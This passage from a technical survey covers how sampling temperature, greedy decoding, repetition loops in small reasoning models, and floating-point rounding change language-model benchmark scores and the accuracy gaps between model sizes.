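| Gap, 1.5B and 0.5B | 31.4 | 22.2 | 12.9 | 11.8 |

On GSM8K, sampling at temperature 1 lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy by 26.6 points and the 7B model's by 11.5, compared with greedy decoding. The 7B model's lead therefore grew from 20.4 points to 35.5. The lead also grew in log odds, from 1.08 to 1.50, so the percentage scale alone doesn't explain the increase.

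The same switch narrowed the gap between the 1.5B and 0.5B models by 9 points. Most of this narrowing comes from the percentage scale, since the 0.5B model started at only 31.7% and had less room to fall. In log odds, the gap barely changed (1.30 and 1.24). On HumanEval, sampling lowered all three models' scores by 17 to 20 points, so the gaps between them barely changed.

The Yi-1.5 family shows the opposite trend on GSM8K. Sampling lowered Yi-1.5-34B's score by 3.7 points and Yi-1.5-6B's by only 1.4, which narrowed the gap between them from 10.9 points to 8.6. Song and colleagues conclude that parameter count does not predict how a model responds to sampling, and their figures support this. The large GSM8K interaction appeared in two Qwen2 models and does not hold for small models in general.

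Their sampling settings were also more random than many users choose. La Rosa lists several default temperatures as of July 2026: 0.6 in the settings that come with Llama-3.1-8B, 0.8 in llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, and 1.0 in the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs. Mistral's documentation suggests 0.15 for its instruction-tuned models.

Many systems also discard improbable tokens before sampling each token, which can affect accuracy as much as the temperature does. In La Rosa's tests, Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, scored 54.0% on MMLU-Pro with greedy decoding, 47.8% at temperature 0.7 and 39.7% at 1.0. Discarding every token less than 5% as probable as the top one raised the score at 1.0 to 50.8%. So people who use the model with such a filter may lose less accuracy at temperature 1 than a test without one suggests.

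### Why many multiple-choice scores barely move

Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, found that temperatures between 0 and 1 had no statistically significant effect on accuracy. They tested nine models, including GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2, on 100 multiple-choice questions, ten from each of ten question sets. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and included one solved example. Each model answered every question ten times at each of 11 temperatures. GPT-3.5 also took a 1,000-question version, and the overall result was the same. When they tested GPT-3.5 on the 100-question exam over a wider range of temperatures, its accuracy fell quickly above 1 and reached zero at about 1.6.

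A hundred questions are too few to rule out a loss of a few points, and most of the nine models scored slightly lower as temperature rose. Llama 2 7B came closest to a significant effect (*p* = 0.07, against 0.96 for Llama 2 70B). But it did no better than guessing, and 39% of its answers had the wrong format, so its result is weak evidence that small models are more sensitive to temperature. Renze and Guven attribute its low *p*-value to a change in how its scores were spread. At temperature 0 it tended to get a question right in all ten attempts or in none, while at higher temperatures it got the same question right in some attempts and wrong in others.

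As in the one-token arithmetic, GPT-3.5's gains on some questions offset its losses on others in two of the question sets, one on legal puzzles and one on SAT mathematics. The test for an effect of temperature was significant on both because scores on individual questions changed, but average accuracy stayed similar.

These results agree with those of Song and colleagues, whose MMLU-Redux scores also moved by less than 3 points. Both groups had the models reason before choosing, so multiple-choice tests differ from math and coding tests mainly in how a small error affects the result. A multiple-choice question has only a few possible answers, so slightly different reasoning often leads to the same option, and even a flawed reply may pick the right one by luck. A wrong digit in a GSM8K solution usually changes the answer, and a wrong token in a program can make it fail every test. Song and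 colleagues likewise attribute the stability of MMLU and MixEval to their limited range of answers.

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) supports this explanation with measurements of how often a model picks the best of four replies. A single judgment was right 72.5% of the time at temperature 0 and 71.7% at temperature 1. Combining eight judgments raised accuracy to 77.1% at temperature 0 and 81.5% at temperature 1, so sampling did better once the evaluator used several draws. The accuracy of combined draws is a different measure from the average score of one draw, and evaluators shouldn't compare it with another model's single greedy run.

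When a bare prompt asks for only the final number, the model also generates little text in which sampling could cause an error. *Reliability Under Randomness* (Grover, 2026) used such a prompt for 240 short problems in arithmetic and variable tracking. Qwen2.5-3B always replied with just a number, and scored 11.7% with greedy decoding and 12.1% at temperature 1. Mixtral 8x7B, which has about 13 billion parameters active for each token, scored 30.4% and 30.3%. The gap between the two models was therefore nearly the same under both settings, at 18.7 and 18.2 points. However, accuracy was so low that sampling had little room to reduce it.

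A model that writes long replies can lose accuracy at higher temperatures even on multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 14 points lower on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, at temperature 1 than with greedy decoding. Between temperatures 0.7 and 1.0, the share of its replies that reached the 1,024-token limit rose from 11% to 22%, and the share in which the program could find no answer rose from 19% to 32%. At 1.3, many of its replies began sensibly but broke down into strings of unrelated words.

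Sampling therefore lowers accuracy most when a correct answer depends on a long or exact piece of text. In *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026), for example, Phi-4 had to write out nested expressions and read them back. Its overall accuracy fell from 35.7% with greedy decoding to 30.7% at temperature 0.4 and 13.9% at 1.0. Accuracy fell from 34.6% to 12.7% for expressions nested five levels deep, but stayed between 53% and 63% for those with two levels.

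### Temperature and size in newer models

The large GSM8K interaction seen in Qwen2 does not appear in Qwen3, which came out in 2025. La Rosa tested three sizes with the built-in reasoning mode off. The prompt still asked for step-by-step working, and the sampled runs used no filter for improbable tokens:

| | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, *T* = 1 | MMLU-Pro, greedy | MMLU-Pro, *T* = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
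| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.5% | 73.7% | 45.5% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.2% | 94.0% | 61.6% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.5% | 94.2% | 60.5% | 59.0% |
| Gap, 8B and 1.7B | 19.0 | 20.5 | 15.0 | 13.3 |

The 1.7B model lost 1.8 points on GSM8K, compared with 26.6 for the older Qwen2-1.5B. La Rosa used only 50 questions per benchmark, so one question is worth 2 points and small changes in the gaps mean little. La Rosa's prompts also differed from Song and colleagues'. Even so, a loss as large as Qwen2-1.5B's would have been easy to see.

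Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, tested two more pairs of models: Qwen-3.5 with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and Gemma-3 with 12 and 27 billion. They ran each model on five benchmarks, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 1. Greedy decoding scored higher in 11 of the 20 comparisons, sampling scored higher in eight, and one was a tie. The largest difference was 2.3 points.

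On GSM8K, switching to sampling changed the Qwen-3.5 gap from 2.6 points in favor of the larger model to 0.8 points against it, and raised the Gemma-3 gap from 5.1 to 8.1 points. These shifts are weak evidence of an interaction because they go in opposite directions and the sampled runs covered only 300 of the questions. On AQUA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, the sampled runs covered all 254 questions, and the gaps changed by 1.4 points for Qwen-3.5 and 0.8 points for Gemma-3, again in opposite directions.

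These comparisons cover mathematics and general knowledge but not code, where Song and colleagues found the largest losses. The nearest recent evidence on code comes from *EVALOOOP* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2025), which has a model write a program, describe it in words, and write it again from the description until the program fails its tests. The models kept almost the same order when the prompt and sampling temperature varied, with rank correlations above 0.95, but the gaps between them could still have changed.

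Some newer models still lose accuracy at higher temperatures. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested six models on mechanics problems at temperatures from 0 to 1. Two Gemma 4 models scored about the same throughout, but the other models' scores fell when they answered without reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter Ministral-3 fell the most, from 54% to 42%. A higher temperature improved the score of gpt-oss-20b with reasoning on. Long reasoning is a separate case, partly because greedy decoding can cause a model to repeat itself in a loop.

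Model size does not determine which models lose accuracy at higher temperatures. In La Rosa's study, six of 13 models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. These six had 3 to 9 billion parameters, yet Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the 13, lost less than a point. The six included two recent models, OLMo-3-7B from 2025 and Qwen3.5-9B from 2026.

Training seems to matter more. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B started from the same base model, but Hermes-3 lost 19 points over that range and Llama-3.1 lost 38. In Grover's test, only OLMoE-7B's accuracy fell steadily, from 5.8% with greedy decoding to 3.8% at temperature 1. It was the only base model tested, but it also had the fewest active parameters, so its decline could be due to its training or its size. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing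 three versions of the same model, Mistral-7B. When the evaluator combined many samples per question, the best temperature was lowest for the base version, higher for the instruction-tuned version and highest for a version tuned for the task.

For current models that don't write long reasoning, greedy decoding is therefore unlikely to distort the accuracy gap between larger and smaller models within the Qwen3, Qwen-3.5 and Gemma-3 families, at least on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. It is more likely to distort comparisons between families. On GSM8K, OLMo-3-7B led Qwen3-1.7B by 14.5 points with greedy decoding and by 7.6 at temperature 1. On MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1-8B led Qwen3-1.7B by 8.5 points with greedy decoding but trailed it by 6.0 at temperature 1. These gaps are imprecise because each benchmark had 50 questions.

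## Why do small reasoning models get stuck in loops under greedy decoding?

A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain-of-thought before it answers. Under greedy decoding, many reasoning models start repeating the same text and continue until they reach the output limit. Within a family, smaller models usually do this more often than larger ones. They probably get stuck because they have learned some reasoning steps poorly. At a hard step, an easy move such as restating the problem can become the most probable continuation, and greedy decoding picks it every time.

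### Loop rates by size

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested nine open reasoning models from 2025 on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They generated 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens and no penalty for repetition. They counted a response as looping if some 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. The table gives the share of looping responses at temperature 0, along with a stricter count that requires 60 repeats:

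| Model | 20 repeats | 60 repeats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 72% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 41% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 22% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 27% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | 9% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% | 41% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% | 41% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% | 42% |

Most of these models come from distillation, in which developers train a smaller student model on text written by a stronger teacher. QwQ-32B is the teacher of the two OpenThinker3 models. A student that learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as rarely as the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of loops.

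Model size predicts loop rates within a family but not between families. For example, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped less often than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which has about 20 times as many parameters.

Harder problems also cause more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest third of problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest third. The Phi-4 models were the exception and looped more on easy problems, because they often found the answer and then repeated a sentence about presenting it.

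Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, found no significant correlation between looping and model size. They used 700 tasks chosen to provoke loops, such as working out a square root to hundreds of digits. Their main results come from temperature 0.6 with a repetition penalty, so they don't test greedy decoding. They also add together two kinds of loop that changed with size in opposite directions in the Qwen3 family:

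| Model | Repeated digits | Repeated sentences | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |

Repeated sentences, which are closer to the loops that Pipis and colleagues describe, became less common as model size increased. They also fell from 45% to 36% between the 7B and 32B versions of R1-Distill-Qwen. Larger models may therefore loop as much as small ones on long digit-by-digit calculations, but probably loop less in ordinary mathematical reasoning.

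### How an easy step becomes the most probable one

Suppose that at some point in a solution, the teacher takes the right next step with probability 0.7 and restates a known fact with probability 0.3. Greedy decoding with the teacher's probabilities would take the right step. But the right step depends on the problem, and the student may be unable to distinguish problems that need different steps.

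Pipis and colleagues work out what such a student learns. Let there be *n* equally common situations, each with its own right step. The teacher takes the right step with probability 1 − *p* and the easy step with probability *p*. A student that can't distinguish the situations must use the same probabilities in all of them: $q_0$ for the easy step and $q_1$ to $q_n$ for the others. Training minimizes the average loss

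$$-p\log q_0-\frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the minimum is at $q_0=p$ and $q_i=(1-p)/n$. The easy step keeps its full probability, and the *n* candidates share the rest equally.

With *p* = 0.3 and five candidates, each candidate has a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14. The easy step, at 0.3, is the most probable, so greedy decoding selects it. Restating a fact doesn't advance the solution, so the student soon faces the same choice and repeats the easy step. Three candidates would be enough, since each would have a probability of 0.23.

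Sampling gives the student a way out. If each step were a single token, temperature would change the chance of restating as follows:

| Temperature | Restates the fact | Restates it ten times in a row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 42% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 30% | 0.0006% |

To see whether this happens in a trained model, Pipis and colleagues built a path-finding task in which a start point leads to a junction with five paths, one of which ends at the goal. They trained a small model of about 85 million parameters on walks that moved toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Only the choice at the junction is hard, because every other point has one way forward.

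Under greedy decoding, the model often moved back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from choosing a path at random. Sampling raised the success rate only to about 20%, because the model had never seen a walk that tried a wrong path and recovered. When the training data included such walks, accuracy was close to zero with greedy decoding and 72% at temperature 1. With shorter paths, the junction was easier to learn and the loops almost disappeared.

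The model in this experiment was large enough to represent the right solution but did not learn it in training, so its loops are not evidence that small size was the problem. Pipis and colleagues consider limited capacity a plausible reason that smaller models loop more, since a smaller model may treat more situations as the same. They also produced such loops in the path-finding task by limiting the model's capacity.

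Pipis and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real model. One AIME problem pairs up twelve letters to form six two-letter words and asks for the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. The student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, counted the pairings correctly, then endlessly repeated that each word is a sorted pair. They cut the response just before the final loop and had both the student and its teacher continue it 50 times at temperature 0.7. GPT-5, as the judge, found a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's. The teacher was much more likely to make progress from the same point, as the explanation predicts, but this is only one example.

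### Returning to the same mistake

A model can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In a second version of the path-finding task, each training walk followed a random path to its end and returned to the start if the goal wasn't there. A model that learned this perfectly would give each of the five paths a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, ranging from about 0.15 to 0.25.

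Such small errors do harm mainly because they tend to persist from one visit to the next. In 80% of consecutive visits to the junction, the model ranked the same path first, so greedy decoding kept sending it down one or two paths, and accuracy was 44%. At the temperatures above zero that Pipis and colleagues tested, accuracy was about 99%.

The model's errors were part of what it had learned, rather than a result of simply copying its earlier choice. The path it ranked second also stayed the same in 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never chose that path. Training the model on walks that favored unvisited paths removed the loops under greedy decoding and raised accuracy to 100%.

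OpenThinker3-1.5B behaved similarly on a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake about the sum of the digits, reached a contradiction and started again, then repeated the mistake several times. When the teacher continued the response from the first contradiction, it found and fixed the error in all five greedy continuations. Later in the same response, the student got stuck listing sets of three digits that add up to 17. When the teacher continued from that point, it looped too, perhaps because the confused text earlier in the response made a loop more likely.

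### How repetition makes itself more likely

Once a loop has started, each repeat makes the next one more probable. In the two AIME examples, the probability of the top token rose toward 1 as the loop went on. Pipis and colleagues produced this effect in the path-finding task by making one in 1,000 training examples an endlessly looping walk. The model behaved almost normally at first, but after several returns to the start it became nearly certain to return again. At temperature 0.2, these examples cut accuracy from 20% to 10% in the version trained without wrong turns.

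Duan and colleagues suggest an explanation based on attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier tokens when computing the next one. In the two models they studied closely, attention went mostly to the very beginning of the text and to the most recent tokens. Once the recent tokens are all repeats, little in the model's input favors anything new. Duan and colleagues also found that the model returned to the same few ideas in different sentences before it started to copy itself exactly.

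A program that searches for exact repeats can miss some loops. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which a reasoning model failed at low temperature by returning to similar text, but none of its responses ended in an exact loop.

### The cost in accuracy

Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, measured what greedy decoding costs two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 300 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems:

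| Model | Greedy | *T* = 0.6 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.7% | 73.3% | 11.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 12.7% | 31.5% | 18.8 |

The figures at temperature 0.6 are averages over 16 samples per problem. Fan does not give an output limit for these results, but reports a limit of 8,192 tokens for another greedy test of the first model. In 92% of that model's greedy failures, the output reached the limit, so part of the accuracy loss depends on how the evaluator scores cut-off outputs.

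The second model in the table is a base model, not a reasoning model, and it loops for a different reason. It often repeats the problem instead of solving it, and 63% of its greedy responses contained repetition loops. Fan trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. After 25 training steps, its greedy accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 9.4% to 63.4%, mostly because it had stopped repeating the problem.

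In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained the same two models with reinforcement learning, then compared decoding methods. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks differed by at most 1.7 points between greedy decoding and temperature 0.6, while R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's still differed by 12 to 18 points. The two models have the same number of parameters, so small size alone doesn't make greedy decoding much worse. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the reasoning model, writes much longer responses, which give it more chances to get stuck in a loop.

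These losses are much larger than the gap of about 2 points between greedy decoding and sampling in many newer models without long reasoning. Greedy decoding also scores lower than sampling here, which is the reverse of the usual result.

### When loops widen the size gap

Suppose a model would answer a share *a* of the questions correctly if it never looped, and that loops make it lose a share *r* of those correct answers. Greedy decoding then costs it *ar*. With *S* for the smaller model and *L* for the larger one, the measured gap changes by

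$$a_S r_S-a_L r_L$$

Loops widen the measured accuracy gap between a smaller and a larger model if the smaller one loses more points. For example, suppose two models would score 50% and 70% without loops. If they lost 30% and 4% of their correct answers, which are the loop rates of OpenThinker3-1.5B and QwQ-32B, their scores would fall to 35% and about 67%, and the gap would grow from 20 points to 32.

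A higher loop rate in the smaller model doesn't always widen the gap. With the R1-Distill-Qwen loop rates of 76% and 37%, models that would score 30% and 70% without loops fall to 7% and 44%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 37. This happens because the smaller model has fewer correct answers to lose, even though it loses a larger share of them. Both examples probably overstate the losses, because loops are more common on hard problems, which the models would often get wrong anyway.

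In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), greedy decoding narrowed the accuracy gap between a larger and a smaller model. The paper tested two Qwen3 models compressed to 2 bits per parameter, which damages them badly. Switching from greedy decoding to temperature 0.6 raised the 32B model's accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0% and reduced the share of its responses that looped from 28.8% to 18.0%. The 8B model's accuracy stayed at 16% to 17% under both settings, with almost every response looping or reaching the output limit. The larger model's lead was therefore about 4 points smaller under greedy decoding, because the smaller model was already failing most problems.

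For undamaged models, the evidence favors a wider gap under greedy decoding, but it is indirect, coming from the loop rates by size and the large accuracy loss in one small reasoning model. *3DCodeBench* (2026), a test of writing code for 3D models, adds some support from newer, closed models. In its tests, greedy decoding greatly lengthened the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Flash models, to about 63,000 tokens per task for Flash Lite, but only mildly lengthened that of the stronger Pro model. Scores for Flash and Pro barely changed between temperatures 0 and 1, though, so longer reasoning doesn't always reduce accuracy.

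### Temperature and the developers' advice

Raising the temperature breaks loops but doesn't correct the probabilities that caused them. In the example with five candidate steps, the student takes the right step in 14% of attempts when sampling at temperature 1. If every other choice leads back to the same point, the student needs about seven attempts on average to get it right, while the teacher needs 1.4.

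The path-finding task shows the same effect. At temperature 1, the model trained on walks with some wrong turns needed an average of 67 tokens, while a perfect learner needed 25. In the version with only small errors, the trained model and the teacher wrote equally long answers. The OpenThinker3 students still wrote longer responses than QwQ-32B at high temperatures, where most loops had disappeared. A tight output limit can therefore lower a small model's score more than a large one's, even when the evaluator uses sampling instead of greedy decoding.

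Developers' temperature recommendations reflect the risk of loops. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* reports that DeepSeek's 2025 documentation for R1 recommends temperatures from 0.5 to 0.7 to prevent endless repetition and incoherent output. The same paper reports that Qwen3's 2025 documentation recommends 0.6 with the built-in reasoning mode on and 0.7 with it off, and advises against greedy decoding. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gives the usual range as 0.6 to 1 and ran gpt-oss-20b at 1, following OpenAI's guidance. Because these values differ between models, a comparison that uses each developer's setting cannot run every model at the same temperature.

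Some evaluators still run reasoning models with greedy decoding. Arthur used it in the main analysis of seven reasoning models, including GLM-4.5-Air and Kimi-K2 Thinking, then repeated the test on three models at their recommended temperatures. *SyntaxBench* also kept greedy decoding when a model's reasoning mode was on, so loops that sampling would have avoided may have lowered its scores in that mode.

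## Does greedy decoding give the same score every time?

Greedy decoding gives the same text, and so the same score, if nothing about the computation changes. A different GPU, number format or batch size (the number of prompts a computer processes together) can change the text. Accuracy then usually changes by a percentage point or two, but it can change much more when a reasoning model is tested on a benchmark with few questions.

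### How rounding changes a token

Greedy decoding involves no randomness, but the logits it compares come from rounded arithmetic. Evaluators usually run open models in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps 7 binary digits after the leading 1. FP16, also a 16-bit format, keeps 10, and the 32-bit FP32 keeps 23. BF16 can represent 1 and about 1.0078 but nothing in between.

If a program rounds after each addition, the sum can depend on the order in which the terms are added. Suppose the logits of "20" and "80" in the yacht problem are each a sum of three terms (a real logit is a sum of thousands). The terms for "20" come from an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025).

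| Token | Terms | Exact sum | BF16, terms 1 and 2 first | BF16, terms 1 and 3 first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 (correct) | 0.0016, 0.0027, 1 | 1.0043 | 1.0078 | 1 |
| 80 | 0.0020, 1, 0.0020 | 1.0040 | 1 | 1.0078 |

For 20, adding the two small terms (0.0016 and 0.0027) first gives 0.0043. This is more than half of the 0.0078 step, so adding 1 rounds the total up to 1.0078. If the program instead adds 0.0016 to 1, the result rounds back to 1, and it does so again after adding 0.0027. For 80, the large term is in the middle, so the same change of order raises the logit instead of lowering it. Greedy decoding therefore picks 20 with one order and 80 with the other. In FP32, the steps near 1 are about 0.0000001, and greedy decoding picks 20 with either order.

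Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition for such a flip. Let the top token *t* and a rival *r* have logits $z_t$ and $z_r$ in one run, and let $\Delta_t$ and $\Delta_r$ be the changes in those logits in another run. The rival overtakes the top token if

$$\Delta_r - \Delta_t > z_t - z_r$$

In the example, the gap on the right is 0.0078 and the difference on the left is 0.0156. Rounding changes are small, so they flip a token choice only when the top two logits are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found 62 flips among 32,640 token choices when they changed the batch size for a small Qwen2.5 model. All 62 occurred where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart, which was true of 4.3% of the choices.

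If the most probable token flips between runs, all the text after it can change. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. One reply continued from "know" and the other from "have", so the model computed all later probabilities from different text. The later near-ties therefore differed too, and replies that split this way seldom become identical again.

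### What changes the order of addition

GPU software splits long sums into parts, and the split depends on the size of the matrices, which depends on how many prompts are in the batch. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran each text twice alone and then once in a batch of 32. The two solo runs never differed. In one comparison of formats, batching changed 320 of 32,640 token choices in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32.

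Even a low flip rate affects many answers. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on GSM8K, about 0.65% of tokens flipped. If each token flipped independently at that rate, 54% of answers of the average length, 119 tokens, would contain at least one flip. In the test, 53.8% of answers changed.

The effect of batch size is easy to miss because it can disappear at particular text lengths. In one study, a model gave identical results at every batch size tested with texts of 512 tokens, but at 256 tokens more than half of the gaps between the top two logits changed. Studies disagree on whether larger batches add more noise. Yuan and colleagues found slightly less variation with larger batches; Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found more; and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no change between batches of 2 and 64.

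An evaluator who uses a model through a provider can't control the batch, because it also contains other customers' requests. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, as quoted by Willison (2025), identifies the varying load from these requests as the main reason that served models give different outputs at temperature 0. It rejects the common explanation that the differences come from GPU cores finishing in a random order, because a typical run of the model contains no additions that depend on which core finishes first. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies the reuse of cached results as another cause in SGLang, a program for serving models, and introduces a deterministic mode for the program.

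### One model on twelve setups

Yuan and colleagues measured how much these differences affect accuracy. They ran four models with greedy decoding on every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They repeated all 12 setups in three number formats. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the setups, in percentage points:

| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
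| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The two R1-Distill models are reasoning models, and the other two are instruction-tuned models from 2024. On the six setups with A100 GPUs, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 AIME problems in BF16, but solved 13 on every setup in FP32.

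One reason the reasoning models' scores varied more is that they may write thousands more tokens after the first difference, which gives them time to try another method, make a new mistake or get stuck in a loop. The length of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's replies to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, compared with 211 for Qwen2.5-7B. The number of changed replies alone doesn't explain the gap, because in BF16 all of Qwen2.5-7B's AIME replies changed too, and for all four models the first difference came, on average, within the first 100 tokens. Another reason is that Qwen2.5-7B solved only about 11% of the AIME problems, so few of its answers were close to changing from right to wrong.

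Reasoning models also seem to face more near-ties. Yuan and colleagues found that the gap between their top two tokens is often tiny, and Du and colleagues counted about 1.7 times as many near-ties in reasoning models as in instruction-tuned models of the same size. Reply length alone matters less, at least for short replies. When Du and colleagues moved two models from GSM8K to harder problems, where their replies averaged 438 and 606 tokens, the share of replies that differed between number formats barely changed.

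The small number of AIME problems makes the variation look worse. If a fair coin decided each of 30 problems, the standard deviation of the score would be 9.1 points, almost exactly the value measured for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. MATH500 has 500 problems, so gains and losses cancel out more. The same model's MATH500 score varied by only about a point, although nearly all of its replies changed.

### Does accuracy move as much as the text?

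Du and colleagues changed only the number format, keeping the GPU and batch size fixed. The BF16 and FP16 versions of TinyLlama-1.1B, a 2024 model, produced identical text on 41 of 100 GSM8K problems. Repeated runs within one format always produced identical text. When both versions used FP32, their texts matched on every problem.

Converting a model to BF16 or FP16 also rounds its stored parameters, so this comparison reflects more than the order of addition. When the parameters were stored in the two formats but all arithmetic was done in FP32, 88% of the texts matched. The other 12% differed because the two versions had slightly different parameters.

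Changing the number format affected accuracy much less than it affected the generated text. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B scored 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16, although only 18% of its outputs were the same in both formats. The scores of three larger models differed by 1 to 4 points between formats. On HumanEval, 74% of Qwen2.5-3B's programs differed, but only four of 164 changed between passing and failing.

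The average score can stay nearly the same even when many answers change. Nine of Qwen2.5-3B's 100 GSM8K answers were right only in BF16, and ten were right only in FP16. If each of those 19 changes had been equally likely to go either way, the score would typically have moved by about 4 points, so it was partly luck that the difference was only 1 point. When Du and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B's chat template, the model scored 66% in both formats, and only two answers changed between right and wrong.

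### Repeatable, precise and typical scores

A score can be reliable by being repeatable, precise or typical, and greedy decoding helps only with repeatability. A score is repeatable if the same run gives the same number again. It is precise if another set of similar questions would give nearly the same number, and typical if it is close to the model's average over many sampled answers.

R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's FP32 score on AIME 2024 is a clear example. It was 43.3% on all six A100 setups, so it was perfectly repeatable. But with only 30 problems, its standard error is

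$$\sqrt{\frac{0.433 \times 0.567}{30}} \approx 0.090$$

or 9 points. Another 30 problems of the same difficulty could easily have given 35% or 52%. Running the same problems again can't reduce this uncertainty.

The greedy score was also 11 points below the model's average of about 54% when Yuan and colleagues drew 64 samples per problem at temperature 0.7. On MATH500, the model averaged about 91% with sampling and 87% with greedy decoding. This model often gets stuck in loops under greedy decoding, which probably explains part of the difference.

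Averaging many samples also makes a score less sensitive to hardware. In BF16, the 64-sample average on AIME had a standard deviation of 0.4 points across the six A100 setups, compared with 5.4 for a single greedy run. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend several sampled runs for evaluators with enough compute, and FP32 for those who rely on one greedy run.

### Do large models vary more than small ones?

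Fu and colleagues tested whether model size affects rounding noise. They ran four versions of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, on a single GPU in BF16. They repeated each test question 50 times, batched with other questions, and measured how much the token probabilities changed. The changes were about the same at all four sizes.

Rounding noise therefore doesn't seem to grow with model size, at least up to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues conclude that its effect on a benchmark depends on how often the model's top tokens are nearly tied and how long its answers are. A larger model could be affected more or less than a small one, since it may write longer answers but have fewer near-ties.

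Du and colleagues' results don't show a trend with size either. BF16 and FP16 gave the same text for 41% of problems with TinyLlama-1.1B, 31% with Llama-3.2-3B and 51% with Mistral-7B. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is about as large as Mistral-7B, never gave the same text in both formats. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), however, cites earlier work to claim that larger models vary more. It also reports that local runs can be repeatable under controlled settings, while providers' services often add variation. In a comparison of small local models with large hosted ones, an effect of hosting could therefore look like an effect of size.

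Large models tend to run under conditions that make their outputs harder to reproduce. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 GB of memory for its parameters in BF16 and 280 GB in FP32, so many evaluators can't use FP32, the more stable format. A model that size also usually needs several GPUs. On one of the two GPU types tested, Yuan and colleagues found more variation with four GPUs than with two, but they found no consistent difference on the other. Their largest model had only 8 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about models that need many GPUs.

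Providers may also use 8-bit formats to save memory. When Du and colleagues ran nearly all of TinyLlama's calculations in FP8, only 10% of its outputs matched those from the BF16 version. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that the same open-weight models have performed differently at different providers, and names chat templates, number formats and serving software as possible reasons.

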